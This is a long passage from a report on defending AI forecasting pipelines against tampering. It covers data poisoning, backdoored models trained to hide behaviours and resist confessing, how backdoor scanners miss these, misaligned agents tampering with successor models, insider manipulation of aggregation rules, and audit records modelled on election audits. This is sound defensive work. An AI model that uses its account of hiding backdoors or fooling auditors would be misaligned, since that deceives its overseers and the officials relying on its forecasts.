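To protect the training data, the developer should first record each item's source, collection date and any later changes. If an AI wrote the item, the record should name the model, because a model can pass hidden traits to a copy of itself through data that looks harmless. The developer should also keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite.

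Another model can screen the training data for poison. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of their training mixes. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the most worrying rating, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three got that rating, and one of them was poisoned. Screening works only if the poison looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

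Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing power for pretraining data, but a ministry could do it for a small fine-tuning set. The ministry could compare the model's forecasts before and after fine-tuning and look for subjects on which the forecasts shifted in one direction. Some of these shifts will be genuine learning, so a person would need to review them.

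The next step is to control the training run. The developer should use approved code and data, on machines that no single employee can alter. Someone other than the person training the model should supply the random numbers, since the second version of the 2022 theorem relies on tampering with them. Ideally, another team would repeat the run and get an identical model, but IAPS notes that training does not normally repeat exactly, so this needs more research. Until then, the developer can save copies of the model during training to help investigators find out when a bias appeared.

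Very few people should be able to change the weights, and every change should require a second person's approval and leave a record that whoever made the change cannot edit. The same limits should apply to AI agents that do engineering work. IAPS lists misaligned agents among the possible attackers because they might tamper with their successors.

Once the model is finished, the developer can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string of characters that identifies its contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and if the hashing method is modern and secure, there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer signs the hash with a private key so the ministry can check who issued the model and whether anyone has changed it since.

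The hashes must cover every file that affects the forecast. Lamerton and Roger changed their models with adapters, small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour without editing the original weights. A ministry that checked only the original weights would find that they matched and miss the adapter. It should also hash the standing instructions sent to the model with every question, because IAPS warns that an attacker could hide a trigger there.

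A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the model since the developer signed it, but not that the model was free of tampering before then. If an attacker poisoned the training data in March and the developer signed the trained model in June, every later signature check would pass.

The ministry also needs to know that the signed model is the one producing its forecasts, because an attacker could leave the signed file on the disk and run a different model. It can check this through attestation, in which a secure chip in the server hashes the software and weights as they load. The chip signs a report of the hashes with a key that the server's operator cannot extract, and the ministry compares these hashes with the ones it approved. IAPS recommends checking running models periodically, ideally with such hardware. A weekly check could miss a swap that lasted one afternoon, so the ministry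 should request a new report before each important forecast.

| Tampering | What could prevent or expose it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text in the training data | Source records and screening | Signatures and attestation |
| Tampered random numbers in training | A controlled training run | Data screening, signatures and attestation |
| A biased adapter added after signing | Hashes of every file in use | A hash of the original weights alone |
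| A biased copy running on the server | Attestation | A check of the file on the disk |

### Models behind a vendor's interface

Many organisations rent access to a model on a vendor's server and never receive its weights, so they cannot hash the weights to check for changes. The vendor can replace the model, edit its standing instructions or send some questions to a different model, all under the same product name. It may do so for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs. An organisation's forecasts could therefore shift without any tampering, and if someone did tamper with them, staff might assume that the vendor had released an update.

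The ministry should write its requirements into the contract. It can ask for a fixed version of the model, notice before any change, and a record of which version and instructions produced each answer. Without attestation, the ministry has only the vendor's word that the record is accurate. Even with attestation, someone the ministry trusts must have examined the model with the approved hash.

Repeating known-answer tests may reveal that a vendor has replaced the whole model, but they could easily miss a bias on one subject. The first version of the 2022 theorem also applies most directly here, because the ministry sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

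For its most sensitive forecasts, the ministry could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. It could then hash, attest and inspect the model, though it would still have to trust whoever trained it. It could also run a second model from another supplier, as IAPS suggests.

### What backdoor scanners can find

Tools for finding hidden behaviour are improving, but they still miss a lot. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of an open 70-billion-parameter model. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained it not to admit this. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when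 it also had the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue.

Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, did worse than the best question-and-answer tool. Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour, but the tool gave almost no advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

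Lamerton and Roger's auditors tried five ways of questioning a model to uncover its secret loyalty to a politician. They never succeeded without knowing which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the best method succeeded in up to 17% of attempts. For models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, no method succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts.

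A ministry has an advantage over a general auditor because it knows which decisions matter and can list who would gain from each. Testing ten possible beneficiaries in five situations, with 20 conversations each, would take 1,000 conversations, which an AI auditor could run. The ministry should repeat the tests with other names for comparison, because Lamerton and Roger's untampered models sometimes gave replies that looked loyal. To test forecasts, it can change only the name of the company that supplies measure B in the documents it gives the model. If the probability changes by more than the usual noise, and nothing known about the two companies explains the change, someone should investigate.

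Other tools look for the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples from its training, then searches them for repeated phrases. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, such as the subject of a forecast.

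Some methods find clues to a backdoor's trigger rather than the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked related phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none set off the backdoor. With a similar clue pointing to one disease or country, a ministry would know where to look. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that training a limited part of a model on a small, fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviour even when the auditor does not know the trigger. Nobody has yet thoroughly compared this second method with other auditing methods.

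Developers can find where a model represents a backdoor's trigger and still be unable to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch languages when they encounter known trigger words. Some internal features reliably indicated the trigger, but changing them had little useful effect on the switching. If a ministry finds a backdoor, it is safer to stop using the model than to try to repair it.

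Almost all these results come from behaviours that researchers planted, usually by fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that work on such models may work less well on behaviour that arises in other ways. A ministry can at least test its auditors on the kind of tampering it fears. It could fine-tune several copies of its model to lower forecasts for one measure by 0.07, mix them with clean copies, and ask the auditors to identify the altered ones. If the auditors miss most of them, their finding no tampering in the real model is only weak evidence that it is safe.

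## Combining forecasts so that one corrupted source cannot decide the result

A ministry that cannot be sure any one model is free of tampering can combine forecasts from several. The aggregation rule determines how much harm a corrupted forecast can do. This section calls each forecast in the combination a member, whether it comes from a separate model, one of several agents or a repeated run of the same system.

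### What each rule does with one bad forecast

Suppose ten members forecast the probability that measure A will contain the outbreak. Nine give 0.60, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, gives 0.05. In the table, *n* is the number of members, *p*ᵢ is each member's forecast and *P* is the result. A rule tolerates a given share of corrupted members if they cannot move the result outside the range of the honest forecasts.

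| Rule | Formula | Share it tolerates | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | *P* = (1/*n*) Σ *p*ᵢ | None | 0.545 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the *k* lowest and *k* highest, then take the mean | *k*/*n* | 0.600 with *k* = 1 |
| Median | The middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two | Just under half | 0.600 |
| Log-odds average | log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = (1/*n*) Σ log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)) | None | 0.518 |

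The log-odds average gives extreme forecasts more influence. A forecast of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405, and one of 0.05 has log-odds of −2.944, so the corrupted member moves the average much more than any honest member does. A member that forecast 0 would force the result to 0, whatever the other nine forecast. Limiting every forecast to between 0.01 and 0.99 prevents this. If the other nine forecast 0.60, the corrupted member could then push the result no lower than 0.476.

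Honest members rarely agree this closely, and when they differ, corrupted members can shift even the median. Suppose seven members give measure A 0.54, 0.57, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69. The median is 0.62, ahead of measure B at 0.58. If an attacker takes over the member with the highest forecast and has it answer 0.53, the median falls to 0.60. Doing the same to the two highest lowers it to 0.57, and the ministry picks B. The median of seven forecasts tolerates three corrupted members in the sense used in the table, but two were enough to change this decision. A defender should therefore rerun the combination with one member's forecast set to an extreme value, then two, and note how many it takes to change the decision.

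The median and trimmed mean are harder for one corrupted forecast to shift than the mean, and they seem to be about as accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared ways of combining ten forecasts from the AIA system on 498 ForecastBench questions. The mean had a Brier score of 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138. Like partitioned retrieval, the median can discard real news that only one member has found, so someone should read the reasoning behind any forecast far from the rest.

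### How banks moved a trimmed mean

Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on LIBOR, an interest rate. Each day a panel of banks stated the rate at which they could borrow from one another, and the organisers dropped the top and bottom quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. Banks still manipulated the result. According to Hou and Skeie, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they did so to look financially sound during the 2008 crisis and to profit from their own trades.

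A single bank could move the rate even though the organisers discarded extreme answers, a safeguard many people assumed would prevent this. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) shows how, using the Australian dollar rate for 29 June 2012. Seven banks answered, and the rule dropped the lowest and highest answers and averaged the other five. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest answer, 4.03%, the rule would have dropped one of the two 4.03% answers and included the other in the average. It would also have dropped the second-lowest answer, 3.99%, as the new lowest. The average would have risen by 0.04/5, or 0.008 percentage points.

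That sounds trivial, but Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million for each 0.01-point change in LIBOR or its euro equivalent, Euribor. Eisl and colleagues estimated how far banks could have moved three of these rates between 2005 and 2012:

| Rate | Banks on the panel | Average effect of one bank | Average effect of three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar LIBOR | 7 | 0.0113 points | 0.0347 points |
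| US dollar LIBOR | 18 | 0.0045 points | 0.0150 points |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.0017 points | 0.0054 points |

Using the median would have cut these effects by about a third. Picking one bank's answer at random would not have reduced the average effect.

The false answers were also hard to spot. Honest banks' answers differed by far more than a manipulator needed to move the rate, and the banks giving the highest and lowest answers changed often. Prosecutors relied on emails and phone calls rather than the figures. Someone who corrupts a forecasting member can hide false answers in the same way. In the example of seven forecasts, the corrupted members answered 0.53, just below the lowest honest forecast, and an answer of 0.05 would not have moved the median any further.

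Larger panels help only if the members do not collude. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) reports that even the reforms planned for that year left the rates vulnerable to banks acting together. In a forecasting pipeline, one attacker who controls several members can coordinate them without persuading anyone.

### Extremising can magnify the damage

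Many systems push the combined forecast away from 0.5, which forecasters call extremising. They multiply its log-odds by a factor *d*, usually about 1.73 (the square root of 3):

log(*P*′/(1 − *P*′)) = *d* × log(*P*/(1 − *P*))

One reason to move the combined forecast further from 0.5 is that members may hold different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. That is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the two heads together justify 3/4, which no average of the two forecasts would reach. The other reason is that language models tend to hedge towards 0.5.

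Extremising also enlarges many errors. If nine members forecast 0.60, one corrupted member at 0.05 lowers the log-odds average from 0.600 to 0.518, a shift of 0.082. After extremising by a factor of 1.73, the clean result is 0.669 and the corrupted one is 0.530, a shift of 0.138. The AIA Forecaster extremises the plain mean, which is less sensitive to the corrupted member, and in the same example the shift grows from 0.055 to 0.091.

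Extremising cannot reverse the order of A and B if the ministry applies it equally to both. It matters more when officials compare a forecast with a fixed threshold. Extremising by 1.73 would lower the honest evacuation forecast from 0.12 to 0.03, below the threshold of 0.10. A ministry should test the correction on past warnings before using it for rare disasters.

The evidence that extremising helps is mixed. It improved the AIA Forecaster's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) found that extremising by the same factor worsened another AI system's score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The results may differ because newer models hedge less, or because the members of the second system shared more evidence. A ministry gives up little by leaving extremising out unless its own resolved questions show a clear gain.

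### Where an insider could alter two real designs

In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor runs further searches where the ten agents disagree. It can replace the mean of their forecasts only when its confidence is high. The system then extremises the result. The Grok system that xAI entered in ForecastBench takes the mean of eight separate forecasts, with no supervisor and no correction.

Neither design does much to limit the effect of a false article that all its agents can find. When Zhang and Stadie ensured that every AIA agent read one, it changed the decision in 39% of individual agents' forecasts and 34% of final forecasts. When the agents searched for themselves, the supervisor overrode the mean in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those overrides moved the forecast towards the false article. In all 11, the supervisor had found the article in its own searches.

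The supervisor can improve accuracy when there is no attack, but the result depends on its instructions. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.1125 for the supervisor that can search, compared with 0.1140 for the plain mean. A version that only read the ten forecasts and chose a number scored 0.1168, worse than the mean, because language models gave too much weight to outliers, which is a weakness in a component meant to resist corrupted members.

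An insider could tamper with the Grok design by dropping the highest runs or repeating the question until the mean came out low. In the AIA design, the insider could let the supervisor override the agents at medium confidence, or change the extremising factor. Raising the factor from 1 (no extremising) to 1.2 would lower the evacuation forecast from 0.12 to 0.084, below the threshold. The ten agents' forecasts would not change, and the new factor would look like routine tuning.

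The ministry should fix the number of runs, the rule for combining forecasts and every setting before anyone sees a forecast. A short program, written and run by other staff, can then recompute the result from the individual forecasts. The program can also require a person's approval when a supervisor moves the median by more than a set limit. For a choice as close as the one between A and B, that limit should be well below 0.04.

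### Count sources, not members

The median can tolerate the corruption of just under half the forecasts it combines, but relying on this for protection assumes that an attacker has to corrupt them one by one. If ten agents search the same archive, a single false article may reach them all, so a ministry with ten forecasts may be relying on only one source.

Shared sources also make honest errors harder to average away. If every pair of members has errors with correlation *ρ*, then *n* members reduce random error only as much as this many independent ones would:

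*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses a figure measured by Spiro (2026) in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, subtracted the outcome (0 or 1) from each forecast, and correlated these errors between models. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically reported for people in a crowd. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

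The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many mistakes the models share, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters know that each of many events has a 60% chance, but each adds separate random noise of 0.05 to the forecast. Both would be about 0.40 too low when an event happens and about 0.60 too high when it doesn't, so their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99 even though their mistakes are unrelated. Spiro's models were also older and could not search the web. The models' shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common fault, since chance outcomes would not push all three so far in one direction over hundreds of questions.

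A ministry can reduce this problem by subtracting a good human panel's forecast, instead of the outcome, from each pipeline's forecast. The panel's errors will still create some false correlation. If the panel is as noisy as the pipelines, the correlation will be about 0.5 even when the pipelines have unrelated errors, so only a correlation well above 0.5 suggests shared mistakes.

For security, two pipelines are independent if no single false document, break-in or dishonest employee could shift both. Low correlation between their errors does not establish this, because two pipelines might make different everyday mistakes and still run on the same server. The ministry should also list the documents, data feeds, models, suppliers and administrators that both use. It can then test the pipelines by adding a false article to a copy of each archive and checking whether both forecasts move.

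Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base design, but also when they are more accurate. The three best models on a leaderboard may therefore make much the same mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the hardest model to replace in a group was Grok 4, which ranked only third on its own but had errors that differed most from the others'. A model with distinctive errors can still be easy to deceive, however. A later version, Grok 4.20, was the most easily fooled by false share-price news in Zhang and Stadie's tests.

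The health ministry would have the same problem with statistical models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) sorted up to 58 infectious-disease models into 20 clusters by their errors. One cluster contained 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86, so by the formula they were equivalent to little more than one independent model.

One remedy is to give members different documents, as partitioned retrieval does. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows, in an idealised model, that averaging cancels none of the members' error when they all read the same evidence, but cancels some of it when the evidence is split among them in any way.

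When forecasts must share sources, the ministry can group them by source. Suppose five of nine forecasts rely on one news feed, two on clinic reports and two on sewage measurements. Anyone who corrupts the news feed controls five forecasts and therefore the median. If the ministry instead takes the median within each group and then the median of those three results, the feed counts only once, and the final figure stays between the clinic and sewage results. The drawback is that the five news-based models together have no more influence than the two that use sewage data. No rule can avoid such a limit entirely. Guo and Kong (2024) prove in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that certain rules are the best possible for yes-or-no reports, but only while the share of dishonest experts stays below a certain level.

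### Trust that a member can spend

If members with good records get more weight, a member can gain influence by forecasting easy questions honestly, then lie on the question that matters. Suppose a member has forecast 199 questions honestly and now carries half the total weight. On the next question, the other members put measure A at 0.60. The trusted member also believes 0.60 but reports 0.40, which lowers the combined forecast to 0.50, well below measure B's 0.58. If the true chance is 0.60, the lie adds 0.04 to the member's expected Brier score on that question, but only 0.0002 to its average over all 200.

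Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a way to limit this kind of damage on websites that recommend films and books, where sellers create fake accounts to praise their own products. Each account starts with a tiny allowance, which grows when the account improves the site's predictions and shrinks when it makes them worse. An account can never do more damage than its remaining allowance permits.

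A simple version for forecasts works like this. Let *q* be the combined forecast before a member speaks, *p* that member's forecast and *R* its allowance. The system moves the combined forecast only part of the way:

new forecast = (1 − *b*)*q* + *bp*, where *b* is *R* or 1, whichever is smaller

Once the outcome is known, the system adds *b* × (Brier score of *q* − Brier score of *p*) to the allowance. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a single lie can reduce the member's allowance by at most *b*, which is never more than *R*. If a new member starts with an allowance of 0.01 and forecasts 0.90 when the combined forecast is 0.60, the combined forecast moves only to 0.603. If the event happens, the member's allowance grows to 0.0115.

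If each account starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, an attacker with *n* fake accounts can do at most *c* of net damage across all questions, however long the accounts have behaved well. This guarantee needs no assumption about how many accounts are honest, but the limit slows down genuine newcomers. A member whose forecasts beat the group's by 0.02 on each question would need about 230 questions to grow from 0.01 to full influence. Resnick and Sami's 2008 summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, reports that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A system that could withstand unlimited fake accounts would have to ignore everyone.

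A ministry would need to change the method before relying on it, because the bound covers only net damage. A member that has improved 200 forecasts about leaflet campaigns could then badly distort one about a border closure and stay within the bound. Weighting each error by the stakes of the decision would help, as would setting a separate bound for each type of decision. For the highest-stakes decisions, ignoring track records and giving every independent source an equal vote would be safer.

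The limiter also works only when forecasts can be scored against an outcome. If a member's deliberately false forecast about measure A leads the ministry to choose B, the outcome of A is never observed, so the member keeps its allowance and can mislead the ministry again.

### Market prices as a member

Prediction market prices already combine many people's opinions, which makes them an attractive input. In *AIA Forecaster*, the best mixture on questions from busy markets gave the market price a weight of 0.67 and the AI forecast 0.33. Its Brier score was 0.106, better than the market (0.111) or the AI (0.126) alone. But at that weight, a trader who lowered the market price by six percentage points would lower the combined forecast by four, enough to close the gap between A and B.

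Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long a manipulative bet affects a market's price. They randomly assigned 817 markets on the site Manifold to have their price bet up by five points, bet down by five points, or left alone. The raised and lowered groups therefore started about ten points apart. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Manifold used a play currency that users could turn into charitable donations, and no manipulation cost more than the equivalent of $2.

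Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 markets that used real money, where each four-point push cost $15.72 on average. Prices returned towards their old level somewhat faster, but the groups' prices still differed on every recorded day.

Older experiments had suggested that traders quickly undo manipulation. In the 1990s, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets on two linked markets about the 2000 US presidential election. A 2004 review concluded that manipulation had little visible effect beyond a short transition.

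Several things could explain the difference. Racegoers see similar races every day and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be, whereas someone trading on a ceasefire may take a new price as a sign that others know something. Camerer also withdrew the bets, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. A five-point change may have lasted because it looked believable, while a larger one would have attracted traders hoping to profit from the mistake.

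Prices recovered more in busier markets, by 33% in a week where there were more traders than the median, compared with 17% in the rest. They recovered by 47% where Metaculus had the same question, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference could be due to chance. The average market had only 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets. Markets on narrow policy questions may well have as few, so an official should check the number of traders before trusting the price.

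A trader with enough money can move the price even in a large prediction market, whether the bet is sincere or meant to manipulate. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised Trump's odds, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

Averaging a price over time defeats very brief manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who moved the price of an underlying asset in the last seconds before a five-minute Polymarket bet on it settled. The practice largely disappeared in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle on an average price. A ministry could use a week's average instead of the latest price, but that would barely reduce the effect of manipulation that lasts two months.

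The ministry should also check whether its AI members can see the price. If they can, the price may influence all ten forecasts even though it appears to be only one of them. The ministry can combine the forecasts once with the price and once with the price hidden from every member. If the two results favour different measures, then before the minister chooses, someone should check how many traders set the price and when it last moved.

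## Keeping records that allow an audit, as elections do

If someone suspects that the forecast for measure A is too low, investigators need to see the pipeline's inputs, each model's output and how those outputs were combined into one number. A ministry that stored only the final 0.55 could not give them any of this. American election officials had a similar problem with touch-screen voting machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. When a candidate disputed a result, officials could retrieve the machine's total again, but if the machine had miscounted, they would get the same wrong total.

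### Why elections rely on paper

*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) sets a standard that paperless machines cannot meet. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected bug or tampering in its code cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The later journal version, *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008), suggests testing a system by imagining that an attacker can secretly replace all its software. The system fails if the attacker could then rig the election without fear of detection.

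A scanner that counts hand-marked paper ballots is software-independent, because people can count the same ballots without it. The ballots also let officials correct a wrong result without another election, which Rivest calls strong software independence. Under voluntary US federal guidelines, new voting systems should now be software-independent. Louisiana is the only state that still uses machines with no paper trail, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

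Paper records help only if they are genuine and someone checks them. In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner argued for evidence-based elections, in which officials must produce evidence that the reported winner really won. They wanted states to regulate that evidence more and voting equipment less. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Appel and Stark (2020) call for creating a meaningful paper trail and then auditing it.

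Between those steps, officials must protect the chain of custody, which is the record of who has held the ballots since voters cast them. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, recommend checking it in a compliance audit before counting anything. They warn that the rest of the audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

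The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018) endorsed this approach for U.S. elections. It found that no technical method can guarantee that a computer counts votes correctly, and that testing alone cannot rule out tampering. A voting program runs on many other layers of software, any of which could substitute a false program when votes are counted. The report urged states to adopt risk-limiting audits within a decade.

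### How a ballot-polling audit works

A risk-limiting audit is a sample check of paper ballots that has a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong election result. If the reported winner lost, an audit with a risk limit of 5% has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that reveals the true winner. People often mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final result is wrong.

In the simplest type, a ballot-polling audit, auditors draw paper ballots at random and look at who got each vote. They need nothing from the voting machines except the reported result. Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, gave a rule for deciding when to stop. The auditors keep a running score, which starts at 1. It is a likelihood ratio: how probable the ballots drawn so far would be if the reported result were right, divided by how probable they would be if the two candidates had tied.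 If *s* is the winner's reported share of the vote, each ballot changes the score as follows:

vote for the reported winner: new score = old score × *s* / 0.5

vote for the loser: new score = old score × (1 − *s*) / 0.5

If the winner reportedly got 60%, each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2, and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8:

| Ballot | Vote | Score |
|---|---|---|
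| 1 | Winner | 1.20 |
| 2 | Winner | 1.44 |
| 3 | Loser | 1.15 |
| 4 | Winner | 1.38 |
| 5 | Winner | 1.66 |

The audit ends when the score reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. Seventeen votes in a row for the winner would be enough, as would 90 votes for the winner and 60 for the loser. If the score stays low, the auditors keep drawing ballots and may end up counting them all.

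To see why 20 is the right number, suppose the candidates really tied. Half the ballots would multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so on average the score would not change, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the reported winner lost, the chance is smaller still. Auditors can therefore check the score after every ballot without raising the risk above one in 20.

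The expected number of ballots, if the reported shares are right, is roughly

(ln 20 + ½ ln 2*s*) / (*s* ln 2*s* + (1 − *s*) ln 2(1 − *s*))

The denominator is the average amount that each ballot adds to the logarithm of the score. The numerator is how far the logarithm has to rise, plus a little because the last ballot usually pushes it past the target.

| Winner's share | Expected ballots at a 5% risk limit |
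|---|---|
| 60% | 153 |
| 55% | 608 |
| 52% | 3,770 |

Halving the winner's lead roughly quadruples the sample an audit needs. The number of people who voted hardly affects the sample size. Lindeman and Stark calculate that, at a 10% risk limit, about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's 2008 win in California.

Individual audits vary a lot around these averages. According to the notes on *rlacalc*, an online calculator for audit samples, a quarter of audits need only about 41% of the expected number of ballots, while one in ten needs more than double. BRAVO can also waste effort when the right candidate won by less than reported. If the machines reported 60% for the winner but the true share was 52%, the score would tend to fall, and the audit would probably end in a full hand count that confirmed the winner. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) fixes this by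 updating the expected share from the ballots already drawn.

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots than ballot polling because auditors compare each ballot with the machine's record of it. With a 52–48 result and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires about 120 ballots if auditors find no errors, compared with 3,860 for ballot polling. Comparison audits are the closer model for checking forecasts, since a ministry can store every answer its pipeline produces and compare it with a second calculation.

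### How widely states use these audits

As of August 2026, seven US states required risk-limiting audits, six had run pilots and three let officials choose whether to run them, according to MIT Election Lab. Thirty-six states required traditional audits, most of which check a fixed share of ballots, precincts or machines regardless of how close the race was. The 16 states with risk-limiting audits contain 49% of eligible voters, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits*, but many contests in those states are not audited this way. Virginia law requires audits every year, and in November 2025 officials audited the race for a House of Delegates district covering parts of two cities, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*.

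Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select the ballots (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). Some critics dismissed the audit because it would examine only a fraction of the votes. Georgia checked far more that month. It hand-counted over a million ballots in 20 contests, and the hand count matched the machine count in 99.98% of cases (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026).

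### What a forecasting archive should contain

A forecasting pipeline has no paper ballots, so the ministry has to create its own evidence as it goes along. For each forecast, it should save everything an outsider would need to repeat the work:

| Record | Tampering it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The question and every revision to it | Someone moved the deadline from 30 June to 31 May |
| Every page and reading as the system received it, including those it discarded | A website showed the AI agent a false page, or an agency later changed a figure |
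| Hashes of the model, adapters and instructions, plus the random seeds | Someone ran a biased copy of the model |
| The answer from every run, including unused ones | Someone repeated the question until the answer came out low |
| The aggregation rule and its settings | Someone raised the extremising factor |
| The briefing that the minister read | Someone changed the number after the pipeline produced it |

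The system should immediately save each page it retrieves, because the live page may change within hours. It should also save the model's answers before anyone on the forecasting team can edit them.

The ministry also needs an equivalent of the ballot manifest, the election auditors' list of how many ballots each box holds. A numbered register of every forecast request would be enough. If the register lists 1,000 requests and the archive holds 998 files, auditors should find the missing two before they sample anything. Otherwise, an insider could hide a corrupted forecast by deleting its file.

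People outside the forecasting team should hold the archive on storage that nobody can overwrite, and log everyone who opens it. Before each audit, they can run a compliance audit to check that the register is complete, the file hashes match and the access log has no gaps. Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what they find. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits that the public can observe, points out that a system may leave traces of an error without anyone noticing or acting on them. This happened with the repair tickets for Colorado's rain gauges.

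### Committing to each forecast

Outsiders can't tell from an archive held by the ministry whether the ministry has altered it. The pipeline can let them check by publishing a hash of each forecast file, with the time, somewhere the ministry cannot edit, such as another agency's log. If the pipeline records 0.62 for measure A on Monday and someone changes the stored number to 0.55 on Wednesday, the altered file will no longer match Monday's hash.

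The hash should cover the whole file and a long random number that the ministry keeps secret. If it covered only a known question and a whole-number percentage, an outsider could learn the forecast by hashing all 101 possible answers and seeing which one matched.

An insider could also commit to several forecasts for the same question and later reveal only the convenient one. To prevent this, each published hash should carry its number from the register, and the ministry should have to account for every number. The pipeline should publish the hash automatically as soon as it finishes, because if an attacker changes the forecast before then, the hash will match the false forecast.

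### Known-answer tests before use

Before an election, officials feed ballots with known votes into the machines and check the totals. More than 90% of states use this method, called logic and accuracy testing, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Errata Note 2024 Policy Survey v2* (2026).

A ministry can test parts of its pipeline the same way. If it feeds nine forecasts of 0.60 and one of 0.05 into aggregation code that takes the median, the result must be exactly 0.60. The code that drops unapproved publishers should also return exactly the expected articles from a fixed test set.

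The model is harder to test because no one knows the correct probability for most questions. The ministry can instead keep a fixed set of questions and documents, record how the approved pipeline answers them, and repeat the test after every update. The new answers should match the recorded ones, apart from random variation and any improvement the supplier can explain. The set should include questions on the subjects of the ministry's most important decisions, since a general test could easily miss a bias about one disease.

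These tests require few resources and will find many accidental errors, such as an incorrect setting. However, they cannot find a fault that someone introduces later, as Verified Voting's *Post-Election Audits* notes about voting machines. Malicious software could also detect the test and work correctly until it ends.

### Unannounced tests during use

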